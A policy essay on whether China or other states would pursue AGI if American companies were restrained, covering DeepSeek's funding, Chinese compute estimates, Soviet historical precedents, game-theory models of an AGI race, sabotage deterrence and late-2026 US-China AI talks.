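DeepSeek shows how state money can enter a laboratory without giving the state formal control. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund until June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of 400 billion yuan. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The national AI fund contributed only about 980 million yuan, or 2% of the total, although observers had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. Liang told investors that he was still pursuing AGI and that DeepSeek's only interest was making models more intelligent.

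State-backed investors played a larger part in the second round, which raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) in the autumn and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan. The buyers included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The largest contributors were still private. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money, while China Mobile and a company owned by the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7%. China Telecom also took part.

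China Mobile put in about 8 billion yuan, 7.7% of the round, for about 1.3% of DeepSeek and no vote. As 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the 31 investors put their money into a holding partnership and have no say in how DeepSeek votes its shares. The first round worked the same way, except that the national AI fund invested separately. If the fund did get votes, they would come with a stake of about 0.25%.

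Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" and argues that its valuation rests on its status as a national champion and on expected long-term state support. That could explain why investors paid so much. Rhodium put DeepSeek's value at 163 times its annual revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. But Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI were also worth about 50 times their revenue, so general enthusiasm for AI must account for some of DeepSeek's high valuation.

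If investors expect a rescue, the private incentive to build AGI in China already depends partly on the state. Moonshot AI's incentive may also be starting to depend on the state. According to China Daily, its new shareholders include China Mobile and funds linked to the governments of Beijing and Shanghai.

### Spending far ahead of revenue

Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as the year before, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. That is 15% to 20% of the American level. Rhodium expects spending to reach about $193 billion in 2027. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of 2026, after taking in 170 billion yuan more than they spent in 2025.

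Seven leading Chinese developers earn about $10.7 billion a year from AI models, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Stan (2026) notes in *China's AI financing gap* that this is less than 8% of China's infrastructure spending for the year. Comparing revenue with infrastructure spending makes China look weaker than it is, because much of the infrastructure serves other customers. By the same rough measure, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about an eighth of the $800 billion that Rhodium expects American data centres to cost this year.

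Some Chinese developers are also growing very fast. Zhipu AI's annual revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Chinese developers make lower profits than US developers, partly because they charge much less. Zhipu AI kept about 26% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its service, compared with about 65% for Anthropic.

People disagree about whether money or chips hold China back more. Logan Wright of Rhodium told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. Liang has said that DeepSeek cannot afford to train the largest models, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, has fallen 43% since late July. Yet DeepSeek raised twice the 50 billion yuan it sought in its second round. Huawei has more orders than it can fill and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves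 global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Chips therefore seem to be the tighter limit at present, at least for the favoured laboratories. A state can fix a shortage of money almost immediately, but fixing a shortage of chips takes years. Even DeepSeek's $15.7 billion would cover less than five months of Anthropic's current spending on computing and infrastructure.

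### What satellite images of Horinger show

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is more direct evidence of the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could handle, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to see which were in use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

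They estimated Horinger's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites that they know of are likely to match it. Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The gap has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would leave Horinger with about 5.5% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

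However, comparing single sites exaggerates China's weakness. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China as a whole had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI used at the time. But those chips belong to many companies, which need most of them to serve customers.

American export policy could change how much computing power China has faster than anything Beijing does. The United States has begun to allow some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which performs about as many operations per second as an H100, and Rhodium says shipments started in August. Selling China 3 million H200s in one year would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

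### Does Beijing have an AGI project?

China has a state-backed AGI programme in a narrow sense. The Beijing Institute for General AI, which opened in 2020 with support from the city government, exists to work on AGI, and the state funds it. But the institute has not built a frontier model. It matters more whether the Chinese government directs an effort large enough to compete with the leading American companies.

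Those who believe Beijing has an AGI project can point to official statements as well as spending. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing institute, urged the government that year to treat AGI like the Mao-era nuclear weapons and satellite programme. State investors have since bought stakes in the leading laboratories, which China Daily describes as a strategic national move towards technological self-sufficiency. The state's heavy spending on chips is also consistent with such a project, since a government that wanted AGI and lacked chips would pay for chips first. Beijing would also have good reasons to hide a project if it had one.

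Sceptics reply that the state's plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to get AI devices and agents to more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the Politburo may have meant systems like ChatGPT. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab examined more than 6,000 registered AI models and found "a free-for-all, not a central plan" (Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have pushed Chinese developers towards kinds of progress other than racing to the frontier.

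The laboratories' behaviour supports the sceptics too. Most let anyone download their models, which helps them spread and brings in improvements, according to *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Luong 2026). A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably not let companies give their best work to its rivals. DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, where it would have to publish its accounts.

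On balance, the sceptics have the stronger case about the present. Beijing supports AI as an industry and pays for some AGI research, but there is no public sign that it directs a frontier AGI effort. Rhodium Group expects that even much more aggressive state investment would go to chips rather than laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares this to China's use of state capital to build up its solar panel and electric car industries, where the government did not need to run the companies itself.

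The believers have a stronger case about what could come next. Beijing has stakes in the laboratories, a growing supply of domestic chips and few legal limits on its power, so it could start a project much faster than Washington. Signs that it had begun would include officials reserving new chips for one laboratory, stopping the release of leading models, cancelling DeepSeek's listing, or moving researchers to a guarded site.

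### The "AI 2027" forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicts almost exactly these changes. In it, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research because his country is falling behind. Companies begin to share their discoveries, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective around the leading laboratory, the fictional DeepCent. China also starts building an enormous data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station.

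| In the scenario, by mid-2026 | In reality, by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | About 9% at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's estimates |
| The state starts to merge AI research | The main laboratories still compete and raise money separately |
| Almost half of China's AI compute serves one group | Horinger, one of the largest known sites, has about 4% of the country's end-2025 total |
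| Over 80% of new chips go to one site | By August, Horinger had received about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold |

The forecast was fairly accurate about China's position and wrong, so far, about Beijing's response. The scenario predicted that a shortage of compute would convince the leadership that it had to centralise. Instead, the state bought small stakes, and the laboratories found other investors. A merger could have begun in secret, and the scenario allows until mid-2027 for the best researchers to come together. But a site that took most of the country's new chips would be very hard to hide, and so far nobody has reported one.

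### When Beijing might take direct control

The Chinese government would give something up by taking over. Laboratories that compete with one another try more ideas than a single project, and a ministry could back the wrong approach for years. Direct control would become more attractive if:

- leaders came to believe that AGI was close and would decide the balance of power
- private investors stopped paying for frontier research
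- chips became so scarce that only a single project could train a competitive model
- a laboratory tried to move abroad or refused to work for the military
- a dangerous accident or theft made officials unwilling to leave powerful models in private hands.

A shortage of chips would be the most practical reason. At the earlier figure for an H100, Horinger could perform about 10²⁷ operations in a year and would need almost ten years for a training run of 10²⁸. All the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 could in principle finish the run in five months, but chips in separate data centres work together much less well. If the government could gather a quarter of them in a few large sites, the run would take about a year and a half. No private company in China could take that many chips from its competitors.

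The second condition is most closely tied to weak incentives. If an American law made American companies stop, it would not bind Chinese laboratories. With fewer competitors, they might even find it easier to raise money, and Beijing could leave them alone. If companies everywhere stopped because AGI no longer looked profitable, DeepSeek and the others would probably lose their investors too. Beijing would then have to pay for the work or let it end, and with no American lead to worry about, it might prefer to spend the money on factories and robots.

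### The Gulf, Europe and Russia

Most of the other governments with large AI plans are partners of the United States rather than rivals. They could still host or pay for AGI development if American companies gave it up.

| Programme | Who owns it | Compute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Falcon models | A company close to the ruling family, and a government research institute | American licence in November 2025 for the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Needs American chips and permission |
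| Saudi Arabia: Humain | The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | The same licensed amount | Needs American chips and permission |
| European gigafactories | Public and private partners together | About 100,000 advanced chips each, according to the original plan | Not yet built; needs American chips |
| Russia: Sberbank and Yandex | A state-controlled bank and a private company | Probably far less than any leading American developer | Sanctions block legal purchases of advanced chips |

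Each Gulf licence covered roughly as much computing power as Horinger has now, counting each chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The Gulf governments can afford more. The Emirates and OpenAI have planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would be large enough for frontier training. But the US government decides how many chips go there, and American companies expect to operate much of the equipment. If the United States banned AGI at home, it could refuse the licences. The Gulf states could still keep the chips they already had, and their money might attract researchers who had lost their jobs elsewhere.

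In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four planned AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven sites for about €30 billion, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If each site had 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the seven together would have about as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But they would be in different countries and serve many users, and Europe has no government laboratory to take them over. Europe does have one unusual strength in ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

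Russia is the clearest case of a government that wants AI but lacks the means. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Sberbank has built its own language models, but Russia makes no competitive AI chips, and many of its software engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia would probably find it easier to copy AGI built elsewhere than to invent it.

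China is therefore the only one of these countries that could plausibly reach the frontier without American consent. It would find this difficult while the frontier keeps moving, but much easier if the frontier stopped.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union caught up with a more advanced rival in this way after the Second World War. Its bomb project began in 1943, and its main laboratory, run by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, still had fewer than a hundred staff in the spring of 1944. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee under his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and gave it almost unlimited resources.

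The Soviet Union was in ruins after the war, but it greatly expanded its atomic bomb project. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites a CIA estimate that the project employed 330,000 to 460,000 people in 1950, most of them in uranium mines. Many workers were prisoners. Kurchatov's team started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought that July that the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

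Spies helped the Soviet project a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, passed on the design of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The Soviet project was also severely short of uranium. Soviet teams found more than a hundred tonnes of it in occupied Germany, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year.

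The project shows that a poor state can match a rich one if it cares enough about the result. But the way the Soviet government got uranium would not work for advanced chips. It could find more uranium by sending more people to dig for it. Adding unskilled workers does not produce more advanced chips, because making them requires machines and materials from specialised companies in several countries, most of which cooperate with the United States.

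The Soviet scientists also knew that a bomb was possible, and they had a design to follow. If American companies stopped before anyone had built AGI, a rival state would have no finished system to copy and no shock like Hiroshima to make the expense seem urgent. But if somebody had already built AGI, a stolen copy would be more useful than Fuchs's information was, because it would be ready to run.

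### Biopreparat and the treaty on biological weapons

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is the more worrying precedent for a ban. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and, before the treaty came into force in March 1975, set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Its scientists also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

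Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the network employed more than 30,000 people in the late 1980s, and the whole weapons programme about 60,000. The network had dozens of sites, including one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in a ten-month wartime campaign.

Western governments had suspicions but did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials persuaded many foreign experts that the victims had eaten infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

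The treaty may even have made biological weapons more attractive, because a country that cheated could expect to be the only one with them. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the United States was cheating too. A state that had promised to stop developing AGI could continue for the same two reasons.

The case is weaker evidence about how long a state could hide an AGI project. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Investigators currently have more to look for with frontier AI, because its chips and electricity use are hard to hide.

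Biopreparat's use of civilian work as cover is harder to dismiss, because civilian computing would hide an AGI project even better. A state that had signed a treaty against AGI could keep large data centres at known locations for permitted work such as weather forecasting and medical research, then secretly train AGI in them. Inspectors who only counted the chips would find nothing wrong, so they would also have to check what the chips were computing.

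## How one outcome can bring about another

Ken Alibek's colleagues went on making biological weapons partly because they thought the Americans were doing the same. One AGI project could likewise lead to another, and so could an attempt to prevent one. Deterring companies in one country might leave an opening for a rival state. One government's project might provoke another's. A government that discovered an illegal project might start its own, and a rival's programme might persuade a government to let its companies resume work on AGI.

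### Would a rival fill the gap?

A common objection to restraining American AI companies is that China would build AGI instead. For that to happen, China would have to want AGI even if it weren't trying to catch up with the United States, have the chips and money to build it, and be able to make progress without American advances to follow.

Chinese developers have learned a lot from American research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and China's leading laboratories still build on it. But Chinese laboratories now publish important work of their own, and *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that their work "isn't all just fast followership". An American ban on large training runs also would not stop universities from publishing.

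Chinese developers can make progress by imitating American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. If American companies kept selling their existing models but trained no new ones, Chinese developers could catch up with those models by copying them, but would then have to do the rest of the research themselves.

China depends most on American chips, which it smuggles in, rents abroad or buys under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If American AI companies stopped buying chips, Nvidia would have millions of them to sell and a strong reason to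 lobby for looser export rules. By slowing American AI companies, Washington could therefore end up speeding up Chinese ones.

A rival that stays close behind the leaders may still depend on them heavily. Suppose AGI is three years away at the leaders' present speed and the rival is nine months behind. The rival's own research moves at a fraction r of the leaders' speed, and it gains the rest by copying, which is easier the further behind it is. While the leaders keep going, the gap stays the same. If they stop, the rival builds AGI after

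T = g·ln(1/r)/(1 − r) + D/r years

Here g is the gap (0.75 years) and D is the distance from the frontier to AGI (3 years). The first term is the time the rival needs to catch up, and the second is the time it needs to cover the remaining distance alone.

| Rival's own speed, compared with the leaders' | Rival builds AGI if the leaders continue | Rival builds AGI if the leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
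| One quarter | after 3.75 years | after 13.4 years |
| One half | after 3.75 years | after 7.0 years |
| Three quarters | after 3.75 years | after 4.9 years |

In each case the rival is the first to build AGI, but it builds it later than it would have by following the leaders. The delay could be over nine years or little more than one, and it can't be inferred from the nine-month gap. The numbers are invented, and the rival's speed might change, for example if it gained researchers and investors who had lost their American projects. But a rival moving at half the leaders' speed would have to almost double its pace to build AGI as early as it would have by following them.

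Mild regulation would probably have much less effect on the race with China. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect of safety rules is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure is 15% to 20% of the American level. If safety rules made each American dollar buy 2% less, the top of that range would rise from 20% to 20.4%. His argument seems right for rules that companies can obey and stay in business, but it is little guide to the effect of a deterrent strong enough to make them stop.

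It is also uncertain whether China would want AGI by then. Beijing shows few signs of directing a frontier AGI effort now, but *Contra Scott* calls this "an unstable parameter", because the Communist Party has often redirected huge amounts of capital once it saw a strategic opportunity. If America withdrew, Chinese leaders might see a chance to take the lead, or they might take the Americans' fear of AGI seriously and hold back.

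### A government project and the rival's answer

Benjamin Todd, a British writer on AI, spent two weeks in China in 2024 and asked people there what might make the country take AGI more seriously. Most didn't know. One suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded in *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire* that a country that wants to keep its lead should avoid announcing such a project, and that it would need much stricter export controls if it went ahead anyway.

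An American project can prompt a rival state to start its own only if the rival notices it, believes it could succeed, and thinks starting its own is a better response than spying or negotiating. The rival must also be holding back, because if it is already doing all it can, an American project won't lead it to do more.

The Genesis Mission has been the only partial test of Todd's argument so far. President Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, but a year later there was still no public sign of a Chinese project in response. Genesis was too small and too narrow to give Chinese officials much reason to fear it. A project that spent $50 billion a year on AGI would be a proper test. Todd advises keeping such a project quiet, but that would be hard because Congress would have to vote for the money.

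A rival may also have an economic reason to respond early. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated competition between two economies with AGI. In some runs the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew until the follower could no longer compete. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. A government that can't tell which kind of lead it faces may therefore start a project as a precaution. The model assumes that AGI stays under control, so it leaves out the risk of losing control, which is the main reason not to build AGI.

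Winning the first race may not end the competition. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks advocates of an American AGI project what they would do after beating China by a year or two. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and have a strong reason to build it before the leader's advantage became permanent. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union but did not use that time to stop the Soviet project.

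Governments can also provoke one another with measures they consider defensive. When one state tries to make itself safer, others can feel less safe, particularly if they can't tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978.

AI controls are easy to misread in this way. The United States justified its 2022 chip controls partly as a way to slow China's military modernisation. A Chinese official could take that as proof that Washington regards advanced AI as a weapon. If Beijing then reserved chips for one laboratory and stopped its researchers from travelling, American officials could see this as the start of a military project. Each government would have some evidence for its fears, even if neither had planned to build AGI.

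Chip controls may already have had some of this effect. A traveller quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* reports that American pressure on suppliers has caused "a coalescence of effort" among Chinese chip companies, though this is one person's impression. The controls have also kept China short of chips, so they may have made Beijing more determined but less able to act.

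### When a rogue company is discovered

A government that caught a company breaking a ban might learn that AGI was much closer than it had thought. The discovery would be a wake-up event only if the company had made real progress. A failed attempt would probably reassure investigators.

Officials would also have to respond by building AGI rather than by enforcing the ban more strictly. Past discoveries have mostly led to stricter rules. After He Jiankui revealed his gene-edited babies, China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In 2004, soon after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's secret trade in nuclear technology was exposed, the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw supplying nuclear weapons to terrorists and other private groups.

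A government that wanted AGI and didn't have it would be tempted to take over an unauthorised company's project. It could seize the company's chips, code and partly trained models, and offer the researchers jobs instead of prison sentences. The temptation was weaker with gene-edited babies, which China didn't want, and with nuclear weapons, which the Security Council's five permanent members already had.

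In the earlier example, a state project was worth trying if its chance of success was above 2%. A discovery that raised officials' estimate from 1% to 3% would therefore change their decision. The seized equipment would also lower the project's cost.

Other countries might not believe that the company had acted alone. Many people in Beijing would take a secret AGI laboratory in Nevada for an American government project, whatever Washington said. The home government could reduce that suspicion by telling its rival early and letting foreign inspectors see the site, but it might not want to show them how close the company had come to building AGI.

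### Lifting the deterrents

A government's most direct response to a rival's programme is to remove whatever is holding back companies at home. It could cap liability, suspend a ban or promise not to seize the results. It would need to believe the rival was serious, have the legal power to act, and still have companies able to resume work.

American politicians already hear this argument. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the host describes business leaders who say the United States will lose to China unless it urgently lifts AI regulation. Others warn that unregulated AI development would create severe risks for America itself. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

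Belief in a rival's AGI programme can lead a government to start its own, even if the rival has none. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology leaders, investors and foundations helped persuade the Biden administration that it was in a race with China to build AGI. Some people who warn about a rival would profit from looser rules, but their warnings may still be right.

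Lifting a ban would not necessarily bring the companies back. Researchers would have found other jobs, and investors would worry that a later government might restore the ban. A strong rival could also take some of the market. The company in the earlier example would no longer expect a profit if its share of AGI's value fell from 30% to 20%. A rival's programme can therefore lead a government to lift its deterrents while giving companies less reason to invest. The government might then have to pay for the work itself.

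Companies may also expect the government to lift a ban once China starts building AGI, which would give them a reason to keep their best teams and chips together. Doing so would make the ban easier to reverse and the pause less convincing to China.

### RAND's model of the race

The rest of the problem is whether two governments could both hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Each can develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The model uses four quantities:

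- *A*, the value of being first
- *B*, the smaller value of being second, since a country can still use AGI that another has built
- *x*, the chance that a country at baseline speed beats one that accelerates, which is below 50%
- *c*, the cost to each country if either accelerates, because hurried development makes a catastrophe more likely

If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates while the other doesn't raises its chance from 50% to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had.

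Suppose being first is worth $5 trillion, being second $1 trillion, and x is 30%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 20% of the $4 trillion difference, or $0.8 trillion. The table shows each country's expected payoff in trillions of dollars.

| | Cost of acceleration: $0.5 trillion | Cost of acceleration: $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 3.0 each | 3.0 each |
| One accelerates | 3.3 for it, 1.7 for the other | 2.8 for it, 1.2 for the other |
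| Both accelerate | 2.5 each | 2.0 each |

With the higher cost, neither country gains by accelerating first. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too, since $2 trillion is more than $1.2 trillion. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The countries can settle on either speed, and they will choose the safer one only if each trusts the other to do so. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so strongly.

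Their second version lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Until then, each earns a return from ordinary AI progress. Let h be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C a country's return in that round if both stay at baseline, and F its return if it alone accelerates. If the countries commit themselves to one speed throughout, both can stay at baseline as long as

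((1 − h)/h) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the lower cost in the table, accelerating alone brings a net gain of $0.3 trillion when AGI arrives. Baseline development has to earn at least $33 billion more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least $300 billion more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, unless the perceived danger also grows.

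If each country can also react to what the other did, it can threaten to accelerate permanently after any violation. This threat can sustain restraint if violations can be detected, AGI is still far off, and steady progress is more beneficial than a race.

### Adding the choice to abstain

The model assumes that somebody will build AGI, so it can't show when nobody would. A simpler game can include that choice. Two states each decide whether to build AGI or abstain, with these invented payoffs:

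- A state that builds AGI alone and keeps control gains $5 trillion, and the other loses $2 trillion of wealth and power.
- If both build and keep control, each has an even chance of being the one that gains $5 trillion or the one that loses $2 trillion. On average, each gains $1.5 trillion.
- If any project loses control, each state loses $20 trillion.
- If both abstain, nothing changes.

At first, private companies pay for the work, and a state can "build" by letting them continue. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to build, and each project has a 5% chance of losing control. A state that builds alone expects to gain $3.75 trillion. If both build, each expects to lose $0.60 trillion, but a state that abstained while the other built would lose $2.90 trillion. Each state therefore does better by building, whether or not the other does.

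Now suppose that both states deter their companies, so either would have to spend $100 billion on its own project. Building alone is now worth $3.65 trillion, and each state loses $0.70 trillion if both build. Building is still the better choice, so deterring companies mainly changes who pays. A state facing a rival's project would stay out only if its own project cost more than $2.3 trillion.

The states' belief about control matters far more. The table shows one state's expected payoff, in trillions of dollars, at the original risk and at a higher one.

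| This state's choice | The other's choice | 5% risk per project | 25% risk per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Abstain | +3.65 | −1.35 |
| Abstain | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Build | −0.70 | −8.01 |
| Abstain | Build | −2.90 | −6.50 |

At 25%, abstaining is better whatever the other state does. Above about 16%, a state would no longer build if the other was already building, and above about 20% it would not build even if the other abstained.

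The physicist Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticises the idea that democracies should race to AGI and use their lead to secure the world. He argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from building AGI first, because nobody knows how to control it. A government that understood this would stop its own companies from building it out of self-interest, without needing to trust the other side. The two governments could then persuade the rest of the world to do the same.

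The conclusion assumes, among other things, that both governments believe the risk is high. If the United States puts it at 25% and China at 5%, only China builds AGI. Safety research could also lower both estimates, and officials may think their own scientists would be more careful than foreign ones.

The game's other assumption is that a second project adds to the danger, because each project has a separate chance of going wrong. If the total risk were 25% whether one state built or both did, a state facing a rival's project would lose $3.98 trillion by building and $6.50 trillion by abstaining. It would build, like the players in Tan's model, because staying out of the race wouldn't protect it from a catastrophe. Both states would still prefer that nobody built, but each would need to trust the other not to build.

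### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that don't trust each other might still hold back out of fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against an American AGI project. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they object that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They expect a threatened state to sabotage it instead.

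*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would openly try to dominate the others with AI. The paper recommends that states make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by putting data centres far from cities.

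Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a government can't easily tell when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. A state can retaliate after a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the danger materialised, relying on uncertain intelligence. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argue that states can protect their computing or spread it out, and that an attack could start a wider conflict.

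In the two-state game, sabotage that only wastes the builder's money is a weak deterrent. The threat works best when carrying it out would be most dangerous for everyone. At a 5% risk of losing control, a state that builds alone expects to gain $3.65 trillion. If sabotage cost that state only its $100 billion project, it would still build unless the attack had at least a 97% chance of success. If the attack also led to a conflict that cost the builder $10 trillion, a 27% chance of success would be enough to deter it.

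Sabotage also works better against some projects than others. A state project with a million chips is a large target, but a rogue company with 10,000 chips may not be, and a foreign government might not know the company exists.

### What it would take for nobody to build

AGI could go unbuilt without any agreement if everyone came to think that it was out of reach. If it still looked achievable, several things would have to be true at once:

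- Companies in every capable country would have to face deterrents strong enough to stop even the boldest.
- Each government that could build AGI would have to think the danger outweighed the gain, even if its rival abstained.
- If a state would still build in response to a rival, it would have to be able to check that the rival was abstaining.
- Governments would have to keep enough control over chips to find illegal projects.
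- Leaders would have to keep the restrictions through false alarms and changes of government.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because the restrictions have to work every year and a single successful project would defeat them. Cheaper training would also let more companies and countries try, so an agreement would need a way to tighten its limits. Governments would probably also have to use the time gained to make AGI safer to build. Otherwise they would face the same choice later, with more companies and countries involved.

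Several of these conditions would be easier to meet if governments believed AGI was very risky. They would then have a reason to deter their own companies and to keep the deterrents in place when a rival state pursued AGI. They would also be more inclined to see a rogue company they discovered as a threat to shut down than as a project to take over. Without that belief, deterring companies mostly leaves the decision about building AGI to governments that still want it.

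### US–China talks at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they are a long way from agreeing not to build AGI. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

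Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The announcement by China's state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), is equally brief and says the next round would take place in November.

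In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A working channel could help if, for example, the United States found a rogue company and wanted to convince Beijing that the company was not a state project. The channel would do less to reassure either government about a project the other wanted to hide.

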